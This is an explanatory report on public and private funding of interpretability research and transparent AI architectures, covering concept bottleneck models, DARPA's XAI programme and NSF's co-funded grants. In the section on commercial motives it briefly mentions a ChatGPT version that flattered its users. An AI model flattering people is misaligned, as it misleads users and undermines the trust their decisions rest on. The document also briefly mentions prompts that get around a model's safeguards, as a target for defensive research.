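# Public and private funding of research into transparent AI architectures

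## What is a transparent architecture, and why would outside funders pay for one?

Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies fund research that aims to make AI models understandable. Some of the money goes to studying existing models, and some to designing new ones whose workings a person can follow. Both belong to interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, in terms people can understand and test. Funding programmes differ widely in who chooses the projects and in what researchers receive besides money, and people disagree about how much difference the funding makes.

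Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A network's architecture specifies which calculations happen, in what order, and which results feed into which others. Developers choose the architecture, but training automatically sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that the calculations use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only have to design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

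One response is post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a model's output after training is over. Such a method might delete words from the input one at a time and record which deletions change the answer. The other response is a transparent architecture, which is designed so that people can follow its internal steps. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for telling the two apart. In a transparent architecture, the readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so changing one of them directly changes the answer.

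### A worked example

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, then computes its answer from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis in knee x-rays. An ordinary network would predict the severity grade directly from the pixels, but this model first uses a function g to turn the image x into ten scores for concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A second function, f, computes the grade from those scores without receiving the image, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

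Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second stage were a weighted sum of only two concepts:

grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × spurs + 0.8 × narrowing

An x-ray that scores 2 for spurs and 1 for narrowing gets a grade of 2.2. A radiologist who notices that the "spur" is a flaw in the image can set that score to 0, and the grade drops to 1.0. (The real second stage was a small three-layer network, harder to read than a sum, but the same edit works on it.)

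Training such a model requires examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the grade. Koh and colleagues could train the two stages separately, one after the other, or jointly. Joint training minimises the error on the grade plus λ times the error on the concepts. The number λ sets how much the concepts count, and when it is zero the model is an ordinary network.

On the x-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 of a grade, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.441. The joint model did worse than the ordinary network on a second task, naming the species in bird photographs using 112 attributes such as wing colour. It got 19.9% wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and about 24% for the two versions with separately trained stages. Koh and colleagues also tested whether the concepts could be recovered post hoc from the ordinary x-ray network by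 fitting a simple readout to it. The readout's typical error on the concepts was 0.68, against 0.53 to 0.54 for the bottleneck models.

The joint version has a known weakness called information leakage. Because the error on the grade also shapes the concept scores, the score labelled "bone spurs" can come to include other information that helps with the grade, making the label misleading. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) treats training the stages in sequence as the compromise. Sequential training reduces leakage, and the second stage still learns from the imperfect scores it will receive in use.

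### Why trained networks are hard to read

Mechanistic interpretability research traces a trained network's behaviour to specific internal parts and computations. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and then test the guess. The first step is difficult because the network's individual units, which are the obvious parts to look at, often respond to several unrelated things.

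The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has units. A team at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but cautioned that it was unclear what would carry over to real ones. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours stored in two dimensions, like three arrows on a flat page, 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, the reading along the red arrow is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which the network can cut to zero. If red and green are both present, each reads 0.5 when it should read 1. Superposition therefore works well as long as features seldom occur together.

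A researcher examining a trained network doesn't know how many of these arrows there are or where they point. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal values as a short list of candidate features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the candidate features.

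Designers can instead try to prevent the tangle. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. The part of the model that performed a given simple task was roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar quality. The part that chose the right closing quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to draw on a page.

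### Rudin's argument, and the reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for transparent designs. Her 2018 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in a journal in 2019, argued that courts and hospitals should use models that people can read instead of relying on post hoc explanations.

Part of the argument is close to a proof. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Even an explanation that always gives the same answers as the model could reach them using different variables. For example, a method that approximates a model from outside can make it look as if the model uses race to predict arrests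 when it uses only age and criminal record.

The other part is empirical. Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and criticised the US defence research agency DARPA for announcing its Explainable AI programme with a chart of the trade-off that had no data behind it. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well. They predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

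That is strong evidence about court records, where each column of the data already means something to a person, but a language model takes in raw words, and nobody can hand it a short list of meaningful columns. Transparent designs have a much weaker record with text. Sharkey and colleagues judged that many attempts to make a network's internal values readable had not performed competitively, and that superposition had returned anyway. Gao and colleagues, in their April 2026 survey, found that researchers had tested most transparent architectures only at small or moderate scale. The OpenAI team reported that its sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing than ordinary models of comparable ability, which rules out building a leading model that way.

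The objection about scale has weakened somewhat since then. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained at the company Guide Labs, with 8 billion weights and a concept bottleneck just before its output. The bottleneck accounts for 4% of the weights. The loss in performance stayed small and constant across a thousandfold range of computing budgets, contrary to the usual assumption that it grows with scale. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times more computing, so some of the gap may come from less training rather than from the bottleneck.

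However, part of each prediction still runs through channels that aren't tied to a named concept. The team also first had to build a library of more than 33,000 concepts and use it to label over a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, which is a different kind of expense. Even so, the objection that transparent designs do not scale now applies only to models well above 8 billion weights, and nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle it at that size.

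### The economic case for outside money

The developer at first pays for the extra computing, concept labels and expert time that a transparent architecture needs, but most of the returns go to others.

Some of the benefits go to other researchers, including rivals. OpenAI released its sparse models, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used one to test whether single weights have a readable meaning. This helps the science but earns OpenAI nothing directly. Transparency can also make a model hard to sell, since a court that has read the three rules doesn't need a licence. Rudin saw no clear business model for transparent models and suggested paying developers a lump sum for a model that then becomes public, which might appeal to academics and charitable foundations.

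Transparency also benefits the people affected by a model's decisions. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in a complicated risk score, while the company that built the score loses nothing. The wider public has an interest too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a national commission's warning that leaders will not adopt AI systems that seem unpredictable, and that operators will mistrust them.

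Economists expect too little work to be done when the developer pays for it and others get the benefit. In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) described this to a US congressional committee as a market failure, in which companies naturally spend less time on understanding how models decide in general than on finding commercial uses. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the research guide for a newer US programme, makes the same case about national security problems that "lack immediate commercial payoff". The logic is sound, but both documents come from people proposing or defending a programme, and Watney gave the committee no estimate of the size of the shortfall.

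But companies already fund a lot of interpretability research. Anthropic paid for the early work on superposition and OpenAI for the sparse models, and researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write the review by Sharkey and colleagues. Companies have commercial reasons to fund this work. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, presents interpretability as a debugging tool in *on optimism for interpretability*, using the example of a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. OpenAI's testers had noticed before release that something felt off, and better tools might have helped them find the cause. Safety is also a motive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can still change the order in which things get built.

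The case against outside funding is stronger for interpretability in general than for transparent architectures. Debugging helps a company with the model it already sells, and post hoc methods are often enough for that. Adopting a new architecture means changing the product, possibly for a worse one. Still, OpenAI and Guide Labs did pay for architecture work, so a funder cannot assume that nobody else is funding it.

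Outside researchers sometimes lack access to models' internals rather than money. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) told the US government that work on "reasoning" models had centred on China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to its models' internals. Bau directs a project that provides such access, and the submission asks for money for it, but the obstacle they describe is real, and a larger grant would not remove it.

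The case for outside funding depends on additionality, the work that would not have happened without the funding. Suppose a foundation gives a laboratory $2 million for a project on which the laboratory would have spent $1.5 million of its own. The foundation will report a $2 million project, but the grant adds only $0.5 million of interpretability research, plus whatever part of the freed $1.5 million the laboratory spends on more of the same. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so additionality is always an estimate.

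### Legal forms and design choices

The legal form of an award determines what each side owes the other. A grant supports a project with a public purpose, usually one the researchers proposed, and they owe the funder honest effort and reports but no particular result. Under a contract, the funder buys something specific, such as a software tool or a set of tests, and can refuse to pay if the researchers don't deliver it. A cooperative agreement is like a grant, except that the funder's own staff are substantially involved in the work. A gift has few or no conditions, and the donor expects nothing specific in return. Some US agencies can also sign "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the usual rules, though Watney noted that agencies often hesitate to use them creatively unless Congress pushes them to. Early architecture research fits a grant better than a contract because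 nobody can specify in advance a design that may not work.

The form leaves a lot open, and two grant programmes can behave quite differently. Five choices account for most of the difference:

1. Who pays. It may be one body, or a public-private programme in which a company or foundation also contributes. A co-funder adds money to a programme that someone else runs, while a pooled fund puts several funders' money through one selection process.
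2. Who sets the agenda. The main instrument is the call for proposals, the public document that states what the funder will pay for, who may apply and how it will judge applications. A call can also discourage: Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) set a high bar for proposals on transparent architectures.
3. Who selects the projects. Under merit review, expert reviewers score proposals against published criteria. Elsewhere a programme manager or a foundation's staff decide.
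4. Who owns the results. Open publication lets others copy the work, which is much of the reason for outside funding. Companies tend to join more readily when the research is pre-competitive, meaning that rivals are willing to share what comes of it.
5. What access comes with the money. An in-kind contribution of computing, model access or staff time can matter more than cash to a university group that wants to train a new architecture at a realistic size, or to compare one with a company's closed model.

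## What did US defence funding of explainable AI buy?

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme ran from 2017 to 2021. It paid eleven teams to build AI systems that explain their decisions, and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The money bought varied prototypes, user studies with thousands of participants and a public collection of software. Less of it funded work on transparent architectures, because most teams built their systems around a neural network and tried to explain it. DARPA also dropped the shared tests that could have shown which approach worked best.

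### Explanations for the user

DARPA began planning the programme in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers before it asked for proposals in August 2016. The call, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes two kinds of user. One is an intelligence analyst who has to decide which items flagged by software in a mass of data are worth investigating. The other tests a new autonomous system, such as a drone, and has to decide how to use it on future missions. DARPA wanted both to have "appropriate" trust in their systems, which includes distrusting them where they are weak.

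The name reflects this focus on users. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by David Gunning and David Aha, says that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted effective explanations and was interested in the psychology behind them. Gunning designed the programme and managed it until 2019, and Aha led its evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory. They point out that some early AI systems could print every step of their reasoning and still left users unsatisfied. DARPA therefore saw a transparent architecture as one possible means to an explanation, and a model that was open to inspection would still have failed if an analyst couldn't follow it.

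The day after the call came out, Gunning briefed possible applicants. The slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), forecast 8 to 12 teams, each receiving about $800,000 to $2 million a year. Every team had to pair a machine learning group with specialists in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Universities and companies could apply together or separately.

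DARPA ruled out grants and instead offered contracts, cooperative agreements and other transactions. It expected monthly reports, documented software and a final technical report. These were demanding terms for research with unpredictable results, but DARPA allowed for the uncertainty by funding several approaches at once and letting the teams choose their own test problems for the first 18 months.

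### What the programme cost

DARPA's budget documents give most of the XAI programme's total funding. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) lists $11.1 million for the 2017 fiscal year. The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26 million for 2020. These four figures add up to about $73 million, but that sum includes the 2020 request and leaves out the 2021 fiscal year, when the programme ended.

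The figures fit what Gunning had told applicants. Eleven teams, each receiving $800,000 to $2 million a year, would cost between $9 million and $22 million a year in total. One of the winners, the company Charles River Analytics, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, or close to $2 million a year, which is near the top of the range. Its team also included Brown University, the University of Massachusetts and a small engineering firm.

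XAI also led to a second programme, Assured Autonomy, which DARPA described as an outgrowth of XAI. In May 2017 DARPA asked for $23.8 million for XAI in the following fiscal year, and its plans included making autonomous systems predictable in uncertain surroundings. By February 2018 the XAI figure had dropped to $18.4 million and DARPA had added $14.7 million for Assured Autonomy, while the budget line that contained both stayed at $82.1 million. Assured Autonomy aimed to guarantee, partly by mathematical proof, that a learning system stays within safety limits. Unlike an explanation, a proof can justify trust in a system whose reasoning nobody can follow.

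### Three routes to an explanation

The call sketched three technical strategies and invited others.

**Interpretable models** are more structured from the start so that people can read them. This is the approach that leads to transparent architectures. One of the call's examples was the Bayesian rule list, a short series of if-then rules learned from data. Cynthia Rudin had helped develop these lists before she became a critic of the programme.

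**Deep explanation** changes or adds to a neural network so that it produces explanations. A team might alter the layers, the training data or the quantity that training minimises. It might also train a second network to generate explanations of the first one's answers.

**Model induction** treats any existing model as a black box. Researchers vary the inputs, watch the outputs, and infer a simpler model that behaves roughly the same way. The resulting explanation is post hoc and open to Rudin's objection that a simpler stand-in must be wrong somewhere.

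Deep explanation covers both changing a network so that its answer depends on readable parts and training a second network to write explanations. Only the first approach ensures that the explanation describes the actual computation. Gunning's (2017) progress briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, shows a picture of a bird with a caption that identifies it as a downy woodpecker because of its black and white colouring and the red spot on its head. A network could learn to write that caption from bird guides while the classifier it explains relies on the tree bark in the background. The call allowed for this kind of explanation, suggesting both training a second network without identifying the features that the first one used and using story generation to "rationalize" a system's reasoning.

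The 2017 briefing lists six teams under deep explanation. The table sorts the other five by how Gunning and Aha describe their work.

| Lead organisation | What the team worked on | Route |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Networks with explicit modules, and second networks that explain them | Deep explanation |
| SRI International | Networks that retrieve and display the evidence for an answer | Deep explanation |
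| Raytheon BBN | Labelling a network's units with concepts | Deep explanation |
| Oregon State | Game-playing programs that learn some of their decisions | Deep explanation |
| PARC | Drone control, linked to a model of human thinking | Deep explanation |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal models of what drives a network's output | Deep explanation and model induction |
| Rutgers | Choosing training examples that explain an answer | Model induction |
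| Texas A&M | Simple models that imitate deep networks | Model induction |
| Carnegie Mellon | Readable decision policies, and explanations of existing ones | Interpretable models and model induction |
| UCLA | Graphs that break scenes and tasks into parts | Interpretable models |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic | Interpretable models |

On this count, only two of the eleven teams worked mainly on interpretable models, and a third divided its effort. The boundaries are loose, because Berkeley's modular networks were also meant to have a readable structure. Still, DARPA spread its money across the routes and put more teams on neural networks than on alternatives. According to the call, deep learning had become so prominent that the programme needed several approaches to it.

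### What the teams built

The Dallas project departed furthest from standard neural networks. It used a family of models, including decision trees, that represent what they have learned as explicit logical structure with probabilities attached. The team used only "tractable" models, which a computer can query efficiently, and tested them on recognising what people were doing in cooking videos. Users could inspect several related explanations, correct the model and suggest alternatives. The team also planned to combine these models with neural networks, which would make the system less transparent.

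UCLA's system already had that mixture. It used and-or graphs, which record a thing's parts and the possible alternatives. In an invented example, making tea might require a cup *and* hot water, where the water comes from a kettle *or* a microwave. Given a video, the system built a graph of the particular scene and could trace how each conclusion followed from its parts. But neural networks extracted the features at the bottom of the graph, so a person could check the step from "cup" and "hot water" to "making tea" but not the step from pixels to "cup".

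Oregon State's design kept a different part of the system readable, the overall plan. A programmer wrote an ordinary program and marked the points where it should learn what to do, such as which enemy to attack in a strategy game. A neural network was then trained to make the choice at each point. These individual choices were not readable, so the team trained another network to summarise each one in a few features, which experts then examined and named.

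To interpret a network directly, researchers at Raytheon BBN matched its units to concepts, so that the system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. This approach depends on each unit representing a single concept, but superposition often causes one unit to represent several.

Charles River Analytics ran experiments on trained networks. The team looked for internal representations of concepts that users care about, systematically added or removed those concepts, and recorded how the output changed. It then built a causal model from the results and presented the model as a narrative. The team tried this on pedestrian detection and on an Atari game. Intervening this way gives better evidence than a resemblance between inputs and outputs because it tests whether a concept affects the output, though it can test only the concepts that someone thought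 to include.

The Rutgers team explained models by example. If a model classified a face as angry, the team's system would pick a few similar training images and a few dissimilar ones. Users need no technical knowledge, but they still have to guess what the chosen images have in common.

### How the teams tested explanations

The Naval Research Laboratory was the programme's evaluator. The psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, helped it write a template for the first experiments, with four conditions. Some participants used the explainable system with its explanations turned on, and others with them turned off. A third condition gave partial explanations, to find out which parts mattered. In the fourth, participants used the best available system that could not produce explanations.

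A hypothetical example shows why all four are useful. Suppose analysts judge 100 flagged video clips and get 80 right with full explanations, 79 when the explanations lack highlighted images, and 70 with no explanations. The explanations help, but the highlighting adds almost nothing. If analysts using the conventional system get 74 right, the real gain is 6 clips rather than 10, because analysts using the explainable system without its explanations get 4 fewer right than those using the conventional one.

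Besides counting right answers, researchers assessed whether users found an explanation clear and useful, could predict what the system would do next, and knew when to rely on it. Prediction is the most informative of these measures for a transparent model. Users may be satisfied with a fluent but false explanation, but if they believe it, they should be bad at predicting the system's behaviour in cases where its real reasons differ from the ones given.

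Gunning and Aha reported encouraging early results. In the Rutgers experiments with unfamiliar images, explanations made people more accurate in reasoning about a model. With familiar images, users could judge accurately how far to trust its predictions. In SRI's first studies, explanations substantially improved users' task performance. The article gives no figures for these effects, so a reader can't tell whether they would matter to a working analyst.

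About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 or so, about 85%, completed it on their own, many on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Large online samples are good for detecting small effects, but the programme's intended users were trained analysts and operators with a great deal at stake. PARC planned to test its system on drone operators and analysts, which is closer to what DARPA wanted to know.

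### What changed along the way

Under the original plan, the teams would spend 18 months demonstrating their systems on problems they chose, then 30 months working on common problems set by the government evaluator. The evaluator would also test existing machine learning methods as a baseline.

DARPA gave up the common problems. Its managers later said it had quickly become clear that exploring many approaches across many subjects would be more valuable. As late as March 2019, however, DARPA's written plans still included testing the systems on government-selected problems in the 2020 fiscal year.

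There were good reasons for the change. A system that answers questions about photographs has little in common with one that flies a simulated drone, and a shared test might have pushed the teams towards whatever it rewarded. But the change left the programme unable to compare the three routes. Eleven teams had tested different systems on different tasks with different people, so their results could not show whether interpretable models did better or worse than explained neural networks.

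The programme had also assumed from the outset that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The call describes the trade-off as inherent, and Gunning's briefings illustrated it with the chart that Rudin criticised for having no data behind it, though DARPA did label the chart "notional". The common tests could have provided evidence about the trade-off, because they would have measured accuracy and the effect of explanations for every team and for conventional methods.

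The psychology team's task shrank as well. DARPA had asked it to summarise existing theories of explanation and turn them into a computational model, a program that would predict how well a given explanation would work. Such a program could have screened designs cheaply before anyone recruited participants. In February 2018 DARPA expected the team to deliver it in the 2019 fiscal year, but the managers eventually called the computational model "a bridge too far". The team instead produced a descriptive model, which sets out how an explanation changes a user's understanding, and how that in turn affects performance and trust. Descriptive models helped researchers decide what to measure, but researchers still had to take the measurements themselves.

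For the final year, the evaluators added an explanation scoring system that rated the design of the user studies, including whether the task, participants, hypothesis and analysis were suitable. It did not measure the quality of the explanations themselves. The system was a sensible response to the loss of the common tests, because it at least held all the teams to the same standard of evidence.

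### How far to trust the programme's verdict

The fullest account of the results is a retrospective published in 2021 by Gunning, his successor as manager, a contractor who supported the programme and the leader of the final evaluation. They openly acknowledged that the computational model was missing. But as people responsible for the results, they had an obvious interest in their overall judgement that XAI had made a significant contribution and had stimulated research inside and outside the programme. The laboratory that ran the tests was independent of the development teams, though hardly of DARPA, and its evaluation leaders helped to write both the 2019 article and the retrospective.

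Contrary to the programme's starting assumption, the managers found that some systems performed better when researchers trained them to produce explanations. This is probably because explanations add information. A network trained only to answer "woodpecker" may use any clue that works, while one that must also mention the bird's red spot is pushed towards a feature that will appear in new photographs. The concept bottleneck model for knee x-rays, which slightly outperformed an ordinary network, may have benefited in a similar way. The managers added that training systems to produce explanations may not always improve performance, and that researchers still had to work out when it does.

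This brought them closer to Rudin, who had called the trade-off a myth. But they still wrote of a "natural tension", and their evidence came from networks trained with extra supervision, not from the readable models that Rudin wanted to replace them with. The 2016 call had recommended funding interpretable models even if their performance was "less than optimal", which assumed that the trade-off existed. With two or three teams working on such models and no common test, XAI was poorly placed to establish whether it did.

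The managers' other lessons are easier to accept because they don't make the programme look better. They found that no single form of explanation works for everyone. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, but AI systems were still far from being able to adjust to their audience in this way. The most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. Researchers often needed a push to work outside their own field, which DARPA gave them by requiring mixed teams. Other funders could do the same at little cost.

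The managers also singled out work at Berkeley on systems that accept advice. In that work, people trusted a system more when they could correct it than when it only explained itself. The finding is useful for designers, but DARPA wanted users to trust systems appropriately, so more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

The XAI Toolkit was the programme's main shared product. DARPA had expected the developers to contribute prototype software to an open-source collection, and the public website that resulted holds the teams' code, papers, reports and lessons. Others can now reuse work that might have stayed in separate laboratories when the contracts ended. The teams built their tools for different problems, so the toolkit is not a single system that an agency could install.

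### A newer programme with stricter demands on design

DARPA has since started a programme on architecture itself. From 2026, CLARA pays for new systems that combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules. The programme ties payments to milestones and sets open-source terms.

Under XAI, a team could explain a model from outside without changing it. CLARA's focus on building new systems leaves little room for that. Automated reasoning can also supply a chain of steps that a person can check one by one, which most XAI prototypes lacked. But if the learned part, such as a neural network, mistakes a bus for a truck, applying the rules correctly to "truck" may lead to a wrong decision, and the record of the reasoning will look sound. UCLA's graphs had the same weakness under XAI, and combining learning with logic does not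 remove it unless the learned part is readable too.

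## How can a donor co-fund government grants without picking the winners?

DARPA paid for XAI itself, but the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research in most fields of science, has brought in partners for several of its AI programmes. Amazon agreed to pay about half the cost of a programme on fairness, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy gave $5 million towards one on safety, and companies and other agencies have joined a network of AI research institutes. NSF kept Amazon and Open Philanthropy out of the decisions on individual projects. Keeping a partner from influencing the subject of the research is harder, because donors usually fund subjects they already care about.

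### Amazon's money and NSF's reviewers

NSF and Amazon called for proposals on fairness in AI in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Henry Kautz, whose NSF division oversaw the programme, told Nextgov that each side planned to contribute about $10 million over three years (*How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*).

NSF listed transparency and explainability among the topics in the first call. A team could study how a model reaches its decisions, or design an interface that makes an opaque system easier to interpret, if fairness was clearly the motive. A readable architecture with no bearing on fairness would not have fit the call. Applicants also had to explain how they would test or deploy their ideas in real systems, which is hard to do with an untried design.

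The awards were small by DARPA's standards. In 2019 NSF planned six to nine awards of $750,000 to $1.25 million each over up to three years. By 2021 it planned to spread the same total, $7.6 million, over ten to twelve awards of at most $1 million. An XAI team could receive $2 million a year, while a three-year NSF project with the maximum award had about $330,000, which might pay for a few researchers but not for training a large model.

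NSF chose the projects by merit review. A programme officer sends each proposal to outside experts, usually between three and ten, who judge its potential to advance knowledge and benefit society. The officer considers their advice but isn't bound by their ratings, and makes a recommendation to a division director, who decides. Everyone who takes part in the decision is either an NSF employee or someone NSF picked.

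Amazon had no part in the selection. Its staff could not observe the review and never saw the proposals. NSF told the company only how many proposals it had received, how many institutions had applied, and how many proposals fell into each rating category. After choosing the winners, NSF gave Amazon the researchers' names, email addresses, institutions and NSF budgets so that the company could pay its share.

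Applicants submitted one budget for the whole project. NSF and Amazon then told the winners how they would divide the cost, and asked for revised budgets. NSF made a grant, and Amazon paid separately, under a contract or as a gift. If a project cost $900,000 and the funders split it equally, the researchers' university would receive $450,000 from each, under separate terms.

According to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, the published award budgets include only NSF's portion, so the $900,000 project would appear as a $450,000 one. These budgets are a fair guide to public spending on the programme, but they understate the size of the projects.

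### What Amazon received

Amazon had no influence over who won, but paying separately let it stay in regular contact with the winners. It could ask researchers for reports in its own format, and for phone calls, meetings or site visits. NSF could join those conversations, but it did not share its own project reports with Amazon and told researchers not to give the company anything confidential. Project teams also had to attend meetings with NSF, industry and other researchers. In 2019 NSF planned two of these a year, one in Washington and one in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters.

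The rules on ownership suited Amazon too. Researchers had to release their source code under a permissive licence such as BSD or Apache, which lets anyone build the code into a closed commercial product. NSF and Amazon generally ruled out the GPL and similar licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Researchers could patent their inventions and delay releasing the related data and software while they filed, but they had to give NSF and Amazon a free worldwide licence to the inventions, which either could extend to others. Amazon's rivals could use the published code as freely as Amazon could, but the terms gave them no general licence to the inventions.

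Amazon's researchers could advise a project or host student interns, but only with the funded team's consent, and the team could ignore the advice. In 2019 NSF set no limits on who could lead a project, but by 2021 it allowed Amazon's employees and consultants to take part only if they had a primary post at another organisation and acted strictly in that role.

### A donation for NSF to regrant

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) began in 2023 as a partnership between NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that worked closely with Open Philanthropy. It was a small pooled fund: Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. The winners dealt only with NSF, and their only obligation to the donors was to acknowledge them in publications.

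In its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF planned to spend $20 million over two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. The donation would cover a quarter of that. NSF expected to make about nine awards in each round, of up to $800,000 for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million for larger ones.

The donors saw far more of the selection than Amazon had. They could observe the review and read the proposals and the reviewers' comments, but not the reviewers' names. NSF also agreed to share the annual and final reports from funded projects. However, NSF made the award decisions itself and barred the donors' employees from taking part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

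This access is useful to a foundation that makes its own AI safety grants, because it can learn who is working on the subject and what reviewers thought of their ideas. The access could also unintentionally influence applicants, since a researcher who hopes to approach Open Philanthropy later has a reason to write an NSF proposal that the foundation's staff will like. It is hard to know whether anyone did so. Amazon's terms removed this incentive by keeping proposals from the company.

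### Why interpretability lost out

In the SLES call, NSF said that safety might require interpretability "in some instances". It meant ways to reverse-engineer a trained model and find unexpected behaviour that outside testing would miss, and ways to improve a model by changing its internal logic. This is close to mechanistic interpretability. NSF did not ask for transparent architectures by name, though a team could have proposed one as a way to build a safer system.

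The harder obstacle was that every proposal had to define safety for the whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and include a plan for demonstrating it. For a drone, the definition might be that it never flies within two metres of a person when the wind is below a certain speed. Engineers have methods for proving or testing such a claim. Researchers who find the part of a language model that closes quotation marks have learned something about the model, but they can't turn that knowledge into a comparable guarantee.

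NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round, and none of its project summaries mention interpretability. Most of the projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or systems that learn by trial and error. Harvard's project covers generative AI such as ChatGPT and seeks mathematical assurance that a system will not stray from its intended behaviour. Princeton's "maximally-symbolic" safety supervisor may be the closest to a transparent design, since its title suggests explicit rules, but its job is to watch a robot and intervene when necessary. The summaries are only a sentence or two each, so some teams may have done interpretability work on the side that the summaries leave out.

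Two awards from 2024 are similar. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an $800,000 project by Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois. They planned to measure inconsistency and false statements using only a language model's output, which also works on closed models. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis received $400,000 to combine control theory with trial-and-error learning, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. Two awards are too few to estimate a share for the second round.

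The researchers' backgrounds help explain the result. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical proof about software) or the study of computer-controlled machinery. The workshop, which Rajeev Alur organised in Philadelphia in February 2025, brought them together with specialists in machine learning theory and language. One group there argued that a model should count as unsafe if it makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons, which is close to an argument for interpretability.

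The participants also proposed using interpretability research to defend language models against attacks, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but cautioned that existing studies sometimes covered only toy examples. SLES could not have funded this defensive work because NSF had excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists the programme as archived.

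Most SLES projects aimed to find ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems, which was Open Philanthropy's stated purpose for its grant. But a donor who wanted transparent architectures from a programme like this would need to get them into the criteria that reviewers apply, because a sentence in the list of possible topics was not enough to produce interpretability projects, at least in the first round.

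### Institutes that choose their own projects

NSF's National AI Research Institutes are much larger awards to groups of universities. In 2023 NSF announced $140 million for seven new institutes, with other federal agencies among its partners. One of them, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), has a $20 million award from NSF and another federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The University of Maryland leads TRAILS with three other universities.

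A donor who co-funds an institute is even further removed from individual projects. NSF selects a consortium with a broad theme, and the consortium can then run its own competitions. In August 2026, for example, TRAILS awarded just over $515,000 to five teams, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000 (Ventsias, 2026). This was the institute's fourth round of seed grants, which pay for early results that a team can use to apply for larger sums elsewhere. The second round gave $685,000 to five projects, according to UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* (2024).

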